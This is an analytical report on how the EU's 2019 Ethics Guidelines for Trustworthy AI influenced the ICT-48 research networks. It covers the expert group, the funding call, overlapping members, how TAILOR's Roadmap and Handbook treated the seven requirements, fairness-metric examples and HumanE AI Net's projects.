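# How the EU's ICT-48 AI research networks used the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

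## The guidelines, the funding call and the people involved in both, 2018 to 2020

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* are voluntary recommendations for people who build or use artificial intelligence. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG, or "the expert group"), a 52-member body appointed by the European Commission, published them in April 2019. In March 2020 the Commission chose four networks of research laboratories, and a fifth project to coordinate them, under the funding call ICT-48-2020. The guidelines and the call grew out of the same EU strategy and share much of their vocabulary, and some members of the expert group went on to help run the networks. It is harder to establish how much of the guidelines' content those members brought to the networks.

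### The expert group and what it wrote

The guidelines and the funding call both grew out of the AI strategy that the Commission presented in April 2018. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes the strategy's three pillars: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. The expert group was part of the third. Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group at the Commission, so her paper is an insider's account and in places a defence.

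The European Commission invited applications to the group on 9 March 2018, according to its announcement of the members. It received about 500, according to AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that won a seat, and appointed 30 men and 22 women. The group had to write the ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations for governments. The first draft of the guidelines appeared on 18 December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments, and the final version followed on 8 April 2019. The rules of procedure called for consensus. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. Nobody did, although Smuha reports that the members argued until the last hour of the last meeting about whether to mention the risks of artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can).

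The document runs from the abstract to the concrete. Trustworthy AI has three components: it is lawful, ethical and robust, the last in both a technical and a social sense. From fundamental rights law the group then took four ethical principles, namely respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From the principles it derived seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) has a summary of each, which in plain words comes to this:

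1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions of their own, and someone can supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attack, works accurately and reproducibly, and has a fallback plan for when it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: whoever runs the system protects personal data, looks after data quality and controls access.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
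5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, on the environment and on future generations.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

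The requirements can conflict. After commenters asked what to do in such cases, the group added a section on trade-offs, under which developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The last chapter of the guidelines turns the seven requirements into a list of practical questions. After a pilot, the group published the final version of this list in July 2020 as a self-assessment questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI).

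Some commenters objected that trust is something between people, and that a machine cannot be its object. The group replied in the guidelines that it meant trust in the whole arrangement around a system, including the people and organisations who develop, deploy and use it. On that reading, a laboratory that improves a model's accuracy or its explanations has dealt with only part of what makes it trustworthy. Redress, for instance, depends on an institution that hears complaints.

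The guidelines are not binding, because expert groups of this kind cannot make law and the Commission had asked for voluntary guidance. Developers must obey the law that the word "lawful" refers to, but they would have to do so even if the guidelines did not exist.

### Objections to the group, and the replies

Industry had the largest share of the seats. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, answered a parliamentary question about the group's make-up in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022). He gave the final composition as 50 experts: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. Some members had left along the way, and the Commission had replaced them from a reserve list, where possible with people of a similar profile. Breton wrote that both documents went well beyond ethics and that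 the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors, which meant a fair number of them. This explains why there were many companies, but it does less to explain why only six experts came from civil society, since consumers, patients and workers are also diverse groups.

Breton's answer about independence was that experts who applied in a personal capacity had to declare their interests, and that the Commission checked the declarations. Those who applied on behalf of an organisation were instead assessed on competence, experience and seniority. That is reasonable for people whose job in the group was to represent an interest, but it means the Commission checked the interests of only some members.

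Smuha defends the group by arguing that it adopted its text by consensus, not by vote, so no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. That is true, but a consensus rule also lets a determined minority hold out against a sentence it dislikes, and industry was a sizeable minority. Her better argument is that members often did not divide along stakeholder lines on the most disputed points, such as artificial general intelligence and a proposed principle of beneficence. However, those were arguably not the points on which companies had most to lose.

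Critics also complained of "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary ethics as a substitute for binding rules. Commenters on the December draft found that it conflated law and ethics, and some suspected that this was deliberate. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. It separated "lawful" from "ethical", which the draft had treated as one component, and stressed that the guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage regulation. Smuha replies that people who objected to voluntary guidelines as such should have addressed the Commission, which had set the task. The group also seems unlikely to have been trying to avoid regulation because, as Smuha points out, it urged the EU in its second document, of June 2019, to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on human lives.

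The objection with the most practical consequences was that the group had only nine months to write the guidelines. Members of the group were among those who complained. They had wanted to test the assessment list on a few real cases before releasing it but ran out of time, so the list went out in April 2019 as a draft for piloting. The final version came fifteen months later, after the Commission had already picked the research networks.

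### The ICT-48 call

In the investment pillar of its 2018 strategy, the Commission announced that it would strengthen Europe's AI research centres and help them work together. It put this into effect through ICT-48, the call that funded the networks under Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme. The call's full text is in *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* on CORDIS, the Commission's public database of the research it funds.

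Most of that text is about research capacity. The Commission considered European AI research good but scattered, and wanted critical mass, closer ties with industry, joint doctoral programmes and a reason for talented people to stay. The wording suggests that ethics was a lower priority. At the end of the opening paragraph, the Commission wrote that the initiative was "also expected to contribute to the development of ethical and trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", which it called the trademark of AI "made in Europe".

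Each network had to work on at least one of four technical topics: foundations of AI together with approaches for trusted AI; the next generation of robots; perception and interaction with humans; and AI hardware and AI "at the edge", meaning on local devices. An applicant could therefore satisfy this requirement by working only on robots or AI hardware. The Commission's examples of trusted AI were explainable AI, unbiased AI, safety, reliability and verifiability, followed by "etc." The call does not mention the expert group or its guidelines.

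The Commission had in mind a contribution of up to 12 million euros for each network and up to 2 million for the coordinating project. With four networks and one coordinator, that adds up to 50 million, the figure in all the announcements.

Of the five winning projects, TAILOR has the closest connection to the guidelines, at least by name, since its subtitle begins "Foundations of Trustworthy AI". Linköping University in Sweden leads it, and its 54 partners in 20 countries set out to combine machine learning with reasoning and optimisation. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, they did so on the theory that purely data-driven systems are partly why people distrust AI. HumanE AI Net, under Paul Lukowicz of the German research centre DFKI, works on AI that strengthens human abilities instead of replacing them. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists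 59 participants besides the coordinator. AI4Media, under Yiannis Kompatsiaris of the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece, develops AI for the media sector. ELISE is a machine learning research network. VISION, under Holger Hoos of Leiden University, coordinates the other four.

Members of CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories launched in June 2018, coordinated four of the five projects, all except ELISE. DFKI celebrated this at some length in its release *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, which is also a good example of how the winners talked in 2020. Hoos spoke of "human-centric, trustworthy AI" and Lukowicz of European ethical values, while AI4Media was to help make ethical, trustworthy AI a worldwide gold standard. All of this can be explained without the Ethics Guidelines.

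### The timetable

The two processes ran side by side for more than two years.

| Date | Expert group | ICT-48 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | The Commission's AI strategy promises ethical guidance | The same strategy promises investment in research centres |
| June 2018 | First meeting | |
| 18 December 2018 | First draft of the guidelines | |
| 8 April 2019 | Final guidelines, with a draft assessment list | |
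| 26 June 2019 | Policy recommendations; pilot of the list begins | |
| July 2019 | | Call opens |
| 13 November 2019 | | Deadline for proposals |
| 1 December 2019 | Pilot closes | |
| March 2020 | | The Commission selects the five projects |
| 25 June 2020 | | The Commission signs the HumanE AI Net grant |
| July 2020 | Final ALTAI | |
| September 2020 | | TAILOR and VISION start |

The call dates come from *AI Excellence in Europe* (2019), a notice by the Bavarian research agency BayFOR. The grant signature date comes from the project's CORDIS entry.

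Applicants therefore wrote their proposals while the expert group was still working. They had the finished guidelines, published three months before the call opened, and the draft assessment list. They could not have had the final ALTAI, which came out after the Commission had signed the HumanE AI Net grant. A network's original plan is therefore likely to mention the seven requirements, but any network that used the final ALTAI must have adopted it during the project.

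### Who was in both

The Ethics Guidelines list the group's members. At least six of them have some tie to an ICT-48 project, though some ties are much stronger than others.

| Tie | Member of the expert group | Project | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads a network | Fredrik Heintz, Linköping University | TAILOR | He coordinates the network |
| Leads a work package | Virginia Dignum, Umeå University | HumanE AI Net | She leads work package 5, on AI ethics and responsible AI |
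| Through an institution | Barry O'Sullivan, University College Cork | VISION, TAILOR | Cork is a VISION partner; his research centre lists both projects |
| Through an institution | Philipp Slusallek, DFKI | HumanE AI Net, VISION, TAILOR | DFKI leads the first, is a partner in the second and lists the third among its projects |
| Through an institution | Raja Chatila, Sorbonne University | HumanE AI Net | He contributed to the plan of a forerunner project |
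| Through an institution | Sabine Köszegi, TU Wien | HumanE AI Net | A centre at her university has a page on the network |

Heintz is the clear case. When Linköping University (2020) announced the selection on 19 March, it introduced him as a member of the expert group and as the head of TAILOR in the same breath. He was also in the leadership of CLAIRE. Dignum's role is nearly as well attested. "We will lead the work package on ethical and responsible AI", she said of her university in an article by Hansson, in *Umeå University partner in 50 million Euros AI research*, and a later page of Umeå University names her personally as its leader. (A work package is a numbered part of an EU project, with its own leader, tasks and reports.)

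The other four need more caution, because an employer's partnership does not show that the person took part. CIIRC CTU's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation of Networks of AI*, a project page from Prague, lists University College Cork and DFKI among VISION's partners, and the Insight Centre, where O'Sullivan works, lists TAILOR and VISION. A centre like DFKI can run several EU projects at once without any given professor taking part in them. The evidence for Köszegi is weaker still, because TU Wien's *HumanE AI Network* is a general statement of the network's aims on the site of one of the university's centres.

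O'Sullivan and Chatila have a more personal link, through HumanE AI (without the "Net"), a one-year preparatory project in 2019. *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019) names both men among its fourteen contributors. James Crowley and others drafted the plan between late September and 20 November 2019, and the ICT-48 call was open for most of that period. Lukowicz approved the plan and went on to lead HumanE AI Net. Two of the plan's five research chapters, "Societal AI" and "AI Ethics, Law and Responsible AI", correspond to the two work packages that Dignum described the following spring. It looks very much as if the network took its outline from the plan. But the plan does not credit contributors by chapter, so it does not show whether O'Sullivan or Chatila worked on the ethics part, and Dignum is not among the fourteen.

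As for the remaining projects, neither Hoos nor Kompatsiaris was a member of the expert group, and the 2020 announcements do not link any of its members to AI4Media or ELISE.

### What the overlap can explain

Most of what the table shows has a simpler explanation than experts writing the guidelines, winning the grants and then applying the guidelines in their own research. Something like that may well have happened with Heintz and Dignum.

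The shared vocabulary is one example, since anyone who wanted money from ICT-48 had a good reason to repeat the call's words "ethical and trustworthy" in the proposal. The Commission may not have taken the phrase from the expert group. "Made in Europe", which appears next to it in the call, echoes the Coordinated Plan on AI, a joint programme of the Commission and the member states from December 2018. Smuha reports that commenters on the draft guidelines had objected to "Made in Europe", arguing that an ethical framework should cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it comes from. The Commission kept the expression in the call, which suggests that the call's drafters were working from the strategy papers and not from the expert group's text.

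It is also not very surprising that some people were involved in both. The Commission selected the expert group partly for proven competence in AI, and it wanted "leading figures in AI" at the head of each network. It was looking for prominent European AI researchers both times, eighteen months apart, so it would find some of the same people. The ideas could also have reached the networks in other ways. CLAIRE had promoted human-centred AI since the month the expert group first met. Crowley and Lukowicz credit "important inspiration" to a work package on human-centric AI in AI4EU, the project behind the EU's shared online platform for AI tools.

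Better evidence of the guidelines' influence would be a theme that appears in them and in a network's plans but not in the call. TAILOR's plans may include one. According to DFKI's *TAILOR*, the network covers explainability, safety, fairness, accountability and reproducibility, privacy, and sustainability. The first three are also in the call, but accountability, privacy and sustainability are in the guidelines and not in the call. Privacy and accountability are weak evidence because both were common themes in AI ethics by 2019, and European data protection law would have led the network to include privacy anyway. Sustainability is stronger evidence because a network about the logical and statistical foundations of AI had no obvious reason of its own to take it up, and the guidelines' sixth requirement provides one.

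Human agency and oversight, the first of the guidelines' seven requirements, is missing from the same list. If TAILOR did start from the guidelines, someone chose which requirements to include. Even a perfect match would not have shown that Heintz introduced them, since the guidelines were public and any partner could have downloaded them.

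## TAILOR: from seven requirements to a research programme, 2020 to 2024

TAILOR's researchers blamed distrust of AI partly on systems that rely on data alone. Their remedy, which determined much of what they took from the Ethics Guidelines, was to integrate learning, optimisation and reasoning. This is "the only way" to trustworthy AI, according to the project's objective in CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*. Learning means finding patterns in data, as neural networks do. Optimisation means searching for the best choice under a set of constraints. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from knowledge written down explicitly, for example as logical rules.

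A hospital that schedules operations could use all three. A learned model predicts from past records how long each operation will take. The hospital writes down its rules, such as that no surgeon works more than twelve hours, and a solver searches for the best timetable that obeys them. A manager can read these rules and a program can check every timetable against them, whereas nobody could find such a rule by reading the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

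This is a good reason to fund the research, but "the only way" goes too far. The Ethics Guidelines do not favour any technique, and a bank's hand-written scoring rule can discriminate as badly as a machine-learned one. The thesis also suited the partners, many of whom came from logic and constraint programming. Europe has a long tradition in these fields, but deep learning had overshadowed them.

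### Writing the Roadmap

TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* ("the Roadmap") sets out the partners' research agenda for 2022 to 2030. Its main authors were Michela Milano of the University of Bologna and Marc Schoenauer of Inria, the French research institute for computing. They read other European AI agendas and sent a questionnaire to an extended editorial board, which included the leaders of the research work packages. They received too few answers to build a roadmap on, so each of the five scientific work packages held a workshop instead. Milano and Schoenauer combined the results with those of three workshops that TAILOR ran with other networks for industry and public bodies.

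More than 80 people discussed the first draft of the Roadmap in February 2022, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022). Linköping University (2022) presented the Roadmap that September and described its intended readers as research funders and decision-makers. Fredrik Heintz, TAILOR's coordinator and a former member of the expert group, argued there that laws and standards must rest on knowledge that researchers can supply.

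The workshops probably produced a better document than the questionnaire would have. But they also let people who were already working on a topic decide which of its questions were open, and a requirement that no research group worked on had nobody to argue for it.

Milano and Schoenauer wrote in the draft that the priorities and their timing were "not yet perfect" and promised a clear plan in a second and final version. In December 2024, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still presented the first version, as a "living document". According to CORDIS, TAILOR and ELISE had meanwhile led work on a joint research agenda for the networks. That work may have covered some of what the second version was meant to do. The evidence for what TAILOR kept and dropped therefore comes from the 2022 draft of the first version.

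### Seven requirements, six headings

The Roadmap lists all seven requirements near its beginning and says it will discuss them "in turn in the next section", but that section has only six headings.

| Requirement in the Ethics Guidelines | Heading in the Roadmap | Examples of research questions | What shrank or disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | In a different chapter: when should a machine ask for human supervision? | Human control as a subject of its own; protection from manipulation |
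| Technical robustness and safety | Safety and robustness | How often, how badly and in which situations does a system fail? | Fallback plans, which come up only under automated AI |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy | Which ways of anonymising data withstand attack? | Data quality and access to data |
| Transparency | Explainable AI systems | How can designers build understandable models, or explain opaque ones afterwards? | Traceability; telling people that they are dealing with AI |
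| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness, equity and justice | What causes decisions to differ between social groups? | Accessibility for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability | How can developers reduce the energy that AI uses? | Effects on society and democracy |
| Accountability | Accountability and reproducibility | Can other researchers get the same result? Who answers for a harm? | Reporting of harm |

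The six headings are older than the Roadmap. They come from TAILOR's third work package, on trustworthy AI, which had one task (3.1 to 3.6) for each of six "dimensions", the project's word for the properties that make a system trustworthy. EU projects normally fix their tasks in the grant agreement, so the partners most likely chose the six when they wrote the proposal in 2019. Milano and Schoenauer took over a list that already left out human agency.

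The requirement for safety and robustness translated best into a research programme. The contributors complained that AI researchers had mostly tested for performance on benchmarks, and that traditional safety engineering does not work for systems that keep adapting while in use. They wanted proof, where possible, that a system meets its specification. Otherwise, they wanted calibration (measuring how often and how much a system may fail) and capability profiling (finding out when it fails). For example, a self-driving car's average error rate is of little use to someone driving in snow if most of the errors happen in snow.

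The researchers kept the part of transparency that they could treat as a technical problem. They wanted models designed to be understandable from the start, and after-the-fact explanations for models that are already opaque. A second program can imitate the whole model in a simpler form, or it can explain a single decision, for instance by finding a change that would have reversed it ("with 300 euros more income a month, you would have got the loan"). Such explanations also need checking, and one proposed measure is fidelity, or how closely the explanation matches what the model does. The researchers left out the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, probably because it falls to whoever runs the system and involves little research.

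The privacy questions are similarly technical. Removing names from a hospital's records does not make them anonymous if date of birth, postcode and sex together still single people out. The contributors therefore asked for anonymisation that withstands sophisticated attacks, and for software that detects privacy risks automatically. One such risk is that an attacker could query a trained model to find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

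Accountability changed the most in character. In the guidelines it covers audits, the reporting of harm, trade-offs and redress. TAILOR paired it with reproducibility, which the guidelines had put under robustness, and distinguished three levels:

- Reproducibility of methods: someone repeats the procedure with the same data and tools and gets the same results.
- Reproducibility of results: a new study using the same methods supports the original findings.
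- Reproducibility of inference: a replication or a reanalysis leads to similar conclusions.

These are useful standards for science, but a model can meet all of them and still leave an injured person with nobody to complain to. In a passage on industry, the Roadmap discusses this "accountability gap", the difficulty of tracing a harm to a human being, and proposes giving individuals rights of action. Such rights are a question for lawyers, however, and most of the research programme was for computer scientists.

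Sustainability in the Roadmap is almost entirely environmental. The contributors wanted designers to judge systems on energy efficiency as well as metrics such as accuracy. They suggested improving efficiency by compressing networks, learning from less data, and using small symbolic models where they suffice. In the same pages they argued that academics needed much larger computing centres to deliver AI that helps the planet. Both may be right, but any AI laboratory would have asked for larger computing centres. A later chapter covers the social half of the requirement in a few general sentences on democracy and the common good.

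### Where human oversight went

The project's objective in CORDIS does mention human agency, promising systems "respectful of human agency and expectations". The most obvious place for it was work package 6, on learning and reasoning in social contexts. But the work package's chapter in the Roadmap treats social context "from a multi-agent standpoint", and most of it is about how artificial agents communicate, negotiate, share resources and learn from one another. People appear as partners to whom a machine must explain its goals. The chapter ends with a remark that teamwork should allow a human to take over when the AI falls short. It has no research question about protecting people's decisions from manipulation, or about what a human supervisor needs to supervise well.

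Work package 5, on deciding and learning how to act, comes closer. Its researchers wrote that an agent able to set its own course of action could get out of control, so humans must specify and oversee what it does. Their main idea was "adjustable autonomy", in which a machine judges whether it should make a decision alone. A simple example is a self-driving car that returns control to the driver. The researchers hoped agents would also ask for supervision when a decision seemed questionable or unethical, and this became one of the Roadmap's long-term recommendations.

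Adjustable autonomy is a serious research goal, but it covers only part of the requirement for human oversight and in a sense reverses it. The guidelines are about people's ability to step in, whereas adjustable autonomy lets the machine decide when to call them. A machine that makes poor ethical judgements will presumably also be poor at recognising when those judgements need checking.

At the outside workshops, participants from the public sector had asked for people to be able to intervene in an AI application at any time, and those from the mobility sector had listed "controllability by humans" as a topic for certification. Both points appear in the Roadmap's chapter on industry and the public sector, but neither led TAILOR to add a seventh dimension.

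### Assess, repair, design

The Roadmap sets researchers the same three tasks for every dimension: to develop methods for assessing whether an existing system complies with the guidelines, for repairing it if it does not, and for designing a new one that complies from the start. These tasks turn the guidelines' values into work that engineers can begin.

The privacy questions fit the scheme well, since researchers can detect the risk, anonymise the data, and build algorithms that respect privacy by design. Explainability also fits, with after-the-fact explanation as the repair. Accountability fits badly, because changing the model cannot fix a company's lack of a complaints procedure. The scheme also depends on "compliant" having a clear meaning, and the guidelines are too general to give it one. The Roadmap's first recommendation is therefore to develop ways of measuring trustworthiness.

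Improving a system on one dimension can also make it worse on another. The Roadmap names several such tensions, including those between accuracy and fairness, between accuracy and interpretability, and between privacy and each of fairness, explainability and transparency. Privacy conflicts with fairness, for example, when an auditor checking whether a lender treats women worse needs to know which applicants are women, but that information has been hidden as a sensitive attribute. The contributors proposed measuring how anonymisation, encryption and added noise affect a model's accuracy, the fairness of its decisions and people's ability to understand the results.

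The contributors also hoped for help from automated AI, the subject of work package 7, in which software chooses and tunes the algorithms. Such software could search for systems that do well on several objectives at once, although the contributors described these methods as still in their infancy. Such a search can show a developer that raising fairness by five points lowers accuracy by two, but someone still has to decide whether to accept that trade-off. The Roadmap has no equivalent of the expert group's rule for cases in which no trade-off is acceptable.

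### The Handbook's two versions

TAILOR's other main product in this area is the Handbook of Trustworthy AI, an online encyclopedia for students, researchers and non-experts. Umberto Straccia and Francesca Pratesi of Italy's National Research Council coordinated it. In *TAILOR Handbook*, a description by the Slovak research institute KInIT, they explained that the field lacked agreed terms and definitions and that they wanted to create a common language. They adopted the expert group's three-part definition of "trustworthy AI" because, as they wrote in TAILOR's *Trustworthy AI*, there was "a general consensus in Europe" to use it.

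TAILOR scheduled the first version for June 2022 (project month 22) and the second for June 2024 (month 46). The first had six chapters, one for each dimension in the Roadmap. The later TAILOR Handbook has seven, each named after one of the expert group's requirements. The chapter on human agency and oversight was therefore new in the second version, and the editors now presented the guidelines as the plan for the whole book.

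The editors also stated where their emphasis differed. Privacy got more attention than data governance, the environmental impact of AI got more than the good of society, and after-the-fact explanations got more than transparency. This list is accurate and matches the Roadmap of two years earlier, but it omits accessibility and human agency, whose chapter is much thinner than the one on fairness. The Handbook's summary of the guidelines, TAILOR's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, includes accessibility under the fifth requirement, but none of the eight main entries in the fairness chapter is about it. The editors covered social effects rather better than they claimed, since TAILOR's index has entries on propaganda, social scoring and the effect of AI on the workforce.

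The new chapter, TAILOR's *Human Agency and Oversight*, is largely the expert group's text. Pratesi and Luciano Siebert adapted it, added some research literature and explained the usual three arrangements for oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's wider effects and can decide not to use it. The chapter's two main entries cover meaningful human control and causal responsibility. Pratesi and Siebert wrote that they knew of no software framework that supports this requirement, whereas the Handbook describes the supply of software tools for fairness as "very large".

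This contrast may explain much of the selection. TAILOR worked most on the requirements for which computer scientists already had methods. That is a sensible way to run a technical network, but it directs research away from the requirement with the fewest tools, where the need may well be greatest.

### Non-discrimination, from guideline to metric

The translation from requirement to research questions went furthest for fairness. The Roadmap turns the guidelines' call for developers to avoid unfair bias into questions about auditing how decisions vary between groups defined by a sensitive characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. The contributors warned against relying on correlations and wanted auditors to work out which variables cause the differences. They also found that nobody had a systematic method for building fairness into systems that classify people, recommend things to them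 or allocate resources among them.

In TAILOR's Handbook chapter, *Fairness, Equity, and Justice by Design*, the computer scientist Salvatore Ruggieri counts more than 20 definitions of fairness in the computer science literature and four ways developers can intervene: clean the training data, change the learning algorithm, alter the finished model, or correct its individual predictions. Two surveys by researchers linked to TAILOR cover similar topics. TAILOR partly funded *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*, by Alves, Bernier and Couceiro. *Assessing and Enforcing Fairness in the AI Lifecycle*, by Calegari, Castañé and colleagues, reviews ways of detecting and reducing bias, which are the assess and repair tasks. Its co-authors include Milano and Barry O'Sullivan, who had been a member of the expert group. Co-authorship links O'Sullivan to TAILOR's leading authors more closely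 than a shared employer does, but it does not show that he worked on the Roadmap.

To see how a metric can be used to apply the guideline, suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a bank for a loan, and the bank's model approves 60 from group A and 40 from group B. One common standard, demographic parity, requires that a model's predictions not depend on the sensitive characteristic, according to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to an open-source software library. The approval rates should then be equal, but here the parity gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

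The number is hard to interpret. With so few applicants, some of the gap could be due to chance, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.34. The result also depends on the formula. FixOut's *Fairness Metrics* gives a measure called disparate impact, which divides one rate by the other, here 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. A bank that approved 6 out of 100 people in one group and 4 out of 100 in the other would have the same ratio but a gap of 0.02.

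Nor does the gap reveal its cause. The applications might break down like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 48 of 60 approved | 16 of 20 approved |
| Large loans | 12 of 40 approved | 24 of 80 approved |
| All loans | 60 of 100 approved | 40 of 100 approved |

The bank approves 80% of small loans and 30% of large ones in both groups. The overall approval rates differ only because group B applies for more large loans. That might clear the bank of discrimination, but it might not if the bank's own staff steer group B towards large loans. The Roadmap's contributors wanted causal analysis for this reason, and such analysis requires knowledge of the bank as well as the data.

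The same decisions can also be fair by one definition and unfair by another. Suppose that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay a loan, and that the bank approves exactly those people. This satisfies "equal opportunity", which requires that people who deserve a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group, but it fails demographic parity by 0.20. To approve 50 people in each group, the bank would have to reject ten who would repay and lend to ten who would not. That may be worth doing if past discrimination shaped the bank's records of who repays, but the metric cannot be used to decide whether it is.

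The score is also the same whether the bank closes the gap by approving 20 more people in group B or by rejecting 20 more in group A. The Roadmap says designers should ask, among other things, which fairness metric is appropriate, and adds that this is "not only an engineering problem". Ruggieri notes that very few studies had looked at whether fairness methods are applicable in practice.

All these calculations include only the 200 people who applied. A blind customer who could not fill in the bank's online form would therefore have no effect on the gap, although the expert group's fifth requirement covers her too.

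## HumanE AI Net and the other networks, 2020 to 2024

While TAILOR's researchers mostly examined AI systems, those of HumanE AI Net wanted to know what happens when people work with them. This brought them closer to human agency and oversight, the requirement that has no heading in TAILOR's Roadmap. But this focus probably did not come from the Ethics Guidelines. HumanE AI, the one-year project that prepared for the network, already aimed for AI that "extends rather than replaces human intelligence", according to CORDIS's *Europe's humane vision for artificial intelligence*. It began on 1 January 2019, two weeks after the expert group published the first draft of the guidelines, so the applicants almost certainly wrote that objective before they could have read any version.

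### The research plan of 2019

James Crowley finished HumanE AI's research plan in November 2019, seven months after the guidelines came out, but he and Lukowicz never name the expert group or cite its text. They come closest in a list of goals that includes compliance with "guidelines for ethical AI", a phrase that could refer to any of the many such documents then in circulation.

One sentence nonetheless suggests that somebody had the guidelines in mind. In a passage on human control over autonomous systems, the contributors wanted designers to respect privacy, foster diversity, avoid discrimination and respect "societal and environmental well-being". The last phrase is the exact name of the sixth requirement, and the rest of the passage matches the first, third and fifth. Robustness, transparency and accountability appear elsewhere in the chapter. The chapter therefore covers all seven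 topics, but it never lists them together, and nobody used them to organise the research.

The chapter's structure comes from *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 book by Virginia Dignum, who sat on the expert group. The book distinguishes ethics in design (how developers go about their work), ethics by design (how a system itself handles ethical questions) and ethics for designers (whether developers understand their own role). Dignum did not contribute to the plan, but two other members of the expert group, Barry O'Sullivan and Raja Chatila, did.

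Many of the chapter's questions are more philosophical than TAILOR's. They include what counts as a moral value, how researchers can measure values, how values change when people and AI systems interact, and what designers should do when two values conflict, for example when a model could learn more from data that the law protects. It is hard to say what experiment would show what counts as a moral value, whereas a TAILOR researcher could at least test whether an anonymisation method withstands an attack.

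The contributors held firmly that people may delegate control to a machine but not responsibility, which stays with a human being or a company. They were equally firm that nobody should use a predictive tool for high-stakes decisions, such as those in health, justice or hiring, if it cannot explain its predictions in meaningful terms. This second position is stricter than anything in TAILOR's scheme of assessing, repairing and designing systems, because it requires an organisation to do without a system that fails this test.

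### Five streams of research

The network ran from September 2020 to August 2024. The list of its five research streams in fortiss' *HumaneAI*, a project page by a partner institute in Munich, has the same titles as the plan's five research chapters:

1. Human-in-the-loop machine learning, reasoning and planning. People correct a system while it learns ("this is wrong because…"), and the system asks them for guidance.
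2. Multimodal perception and modelling. Systems combine sight, sound and other signals to interpret what people are doing and feeling.
3. Human-AI interaction and collaboration. People and machines share a task, for which each needs some idea of what the other knows and intends.
4. Societal AI. Researchers study the combined effect of many people using many AI systems.
5. AI ethics, law and responsible AI. Dignum led the corresponding work package, the network's fifth.

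The fourth stream covers much of what TAILOR's Roadmap left out of the sixth requirement. Crowley and Lukowicz give the example of satellite navigation. Each driver gets a sensible route around a traffic jam, and can see why it is sensible, but together the drivers block the side streets. Testing the navigation program on one driver at a time would not reveal the problem. The contributors thought that social media recommendations could similarly produce echo chambers even though each one suits its reader. The plan covers the environmental half of the requirement less well. It treats sustainability mostly as a goal for society and does not include AI's own energy use as a research topic.

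### What the micro-projects did

HumanE AI Net did most of its research in micro-projects, in which two or more partners worked together for typically one to four months and had to produce a tangible result, such as a paper, a dataset or a demonstration. In the first 18 months, the partners started nearly 70 micro-projects and published 82 papers, according to the network's report on CORDIS. The format made it easy for a philosopher or a bank to work with a computer scientist on one question, but it was less suited to studying how well people supervise a system after using it for two years.

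One micro-project studied the Ethics Guidelines themselves. Karen Joisten and Ettore Barbagallo, philosophers in Kaiserslautern, wanted to know how the expert group's language shapes the way people think about AI. They worried that as machines come to resemble living things, people will credit them with human qualities. They planned to spend two months analysing how the guidelines describe AI systems and their interaction with people, and two more generalising the results and proposing clearer terms, according to RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau's *HumanE AI Network*. The output was a research seminar in the winter of 2023 to 2024.

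Silicon Republic's summary of the first requirement, for example, begins, "AI systems should enable equitable societies". As worded, the moral duty falls on the machine, although the expert group meant it for the people who build and run the machine. The project fits best under transparency, since a person who is told that she is talking to a machine may still treat it as a person. It is also the most explicit use of the guidelines in the network's research, and a critical one, because the philosophers examined the text instead of applying it.

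A second micro-project addressed the fifth requirement, non-discrimination and fairness. Dilhan Thilakarathne of the bank ING and Andrea Aler Tubella of Umeå University asked whether the stage at which a developer corrects an unfair model matters ethically. They compared in-processing, which changes the learning algorithm, with post-processing, which alters the finished model's results, and discussed credit risk. According to AI4Europe, they found that the choice is "not value-free", because it influences whom the correction affects. The finding held for different implementations of the methods.

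The bank from the previous section shows how this can happen. It approved 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and now wants to approve 50 from each. With post-processing, it could keep the model's scores and move the pass marks. Ten people in group A who had only just passed would lose their loans, and ten in group B who had only just failed would get one. With in-processing, the bank would train a new model, which might give less weight to income and more to savings, and so rank all 200 people differently. Both methods could bring the parity gap to zero by approving 50 from each group, but they would not necessarily approve the same people.

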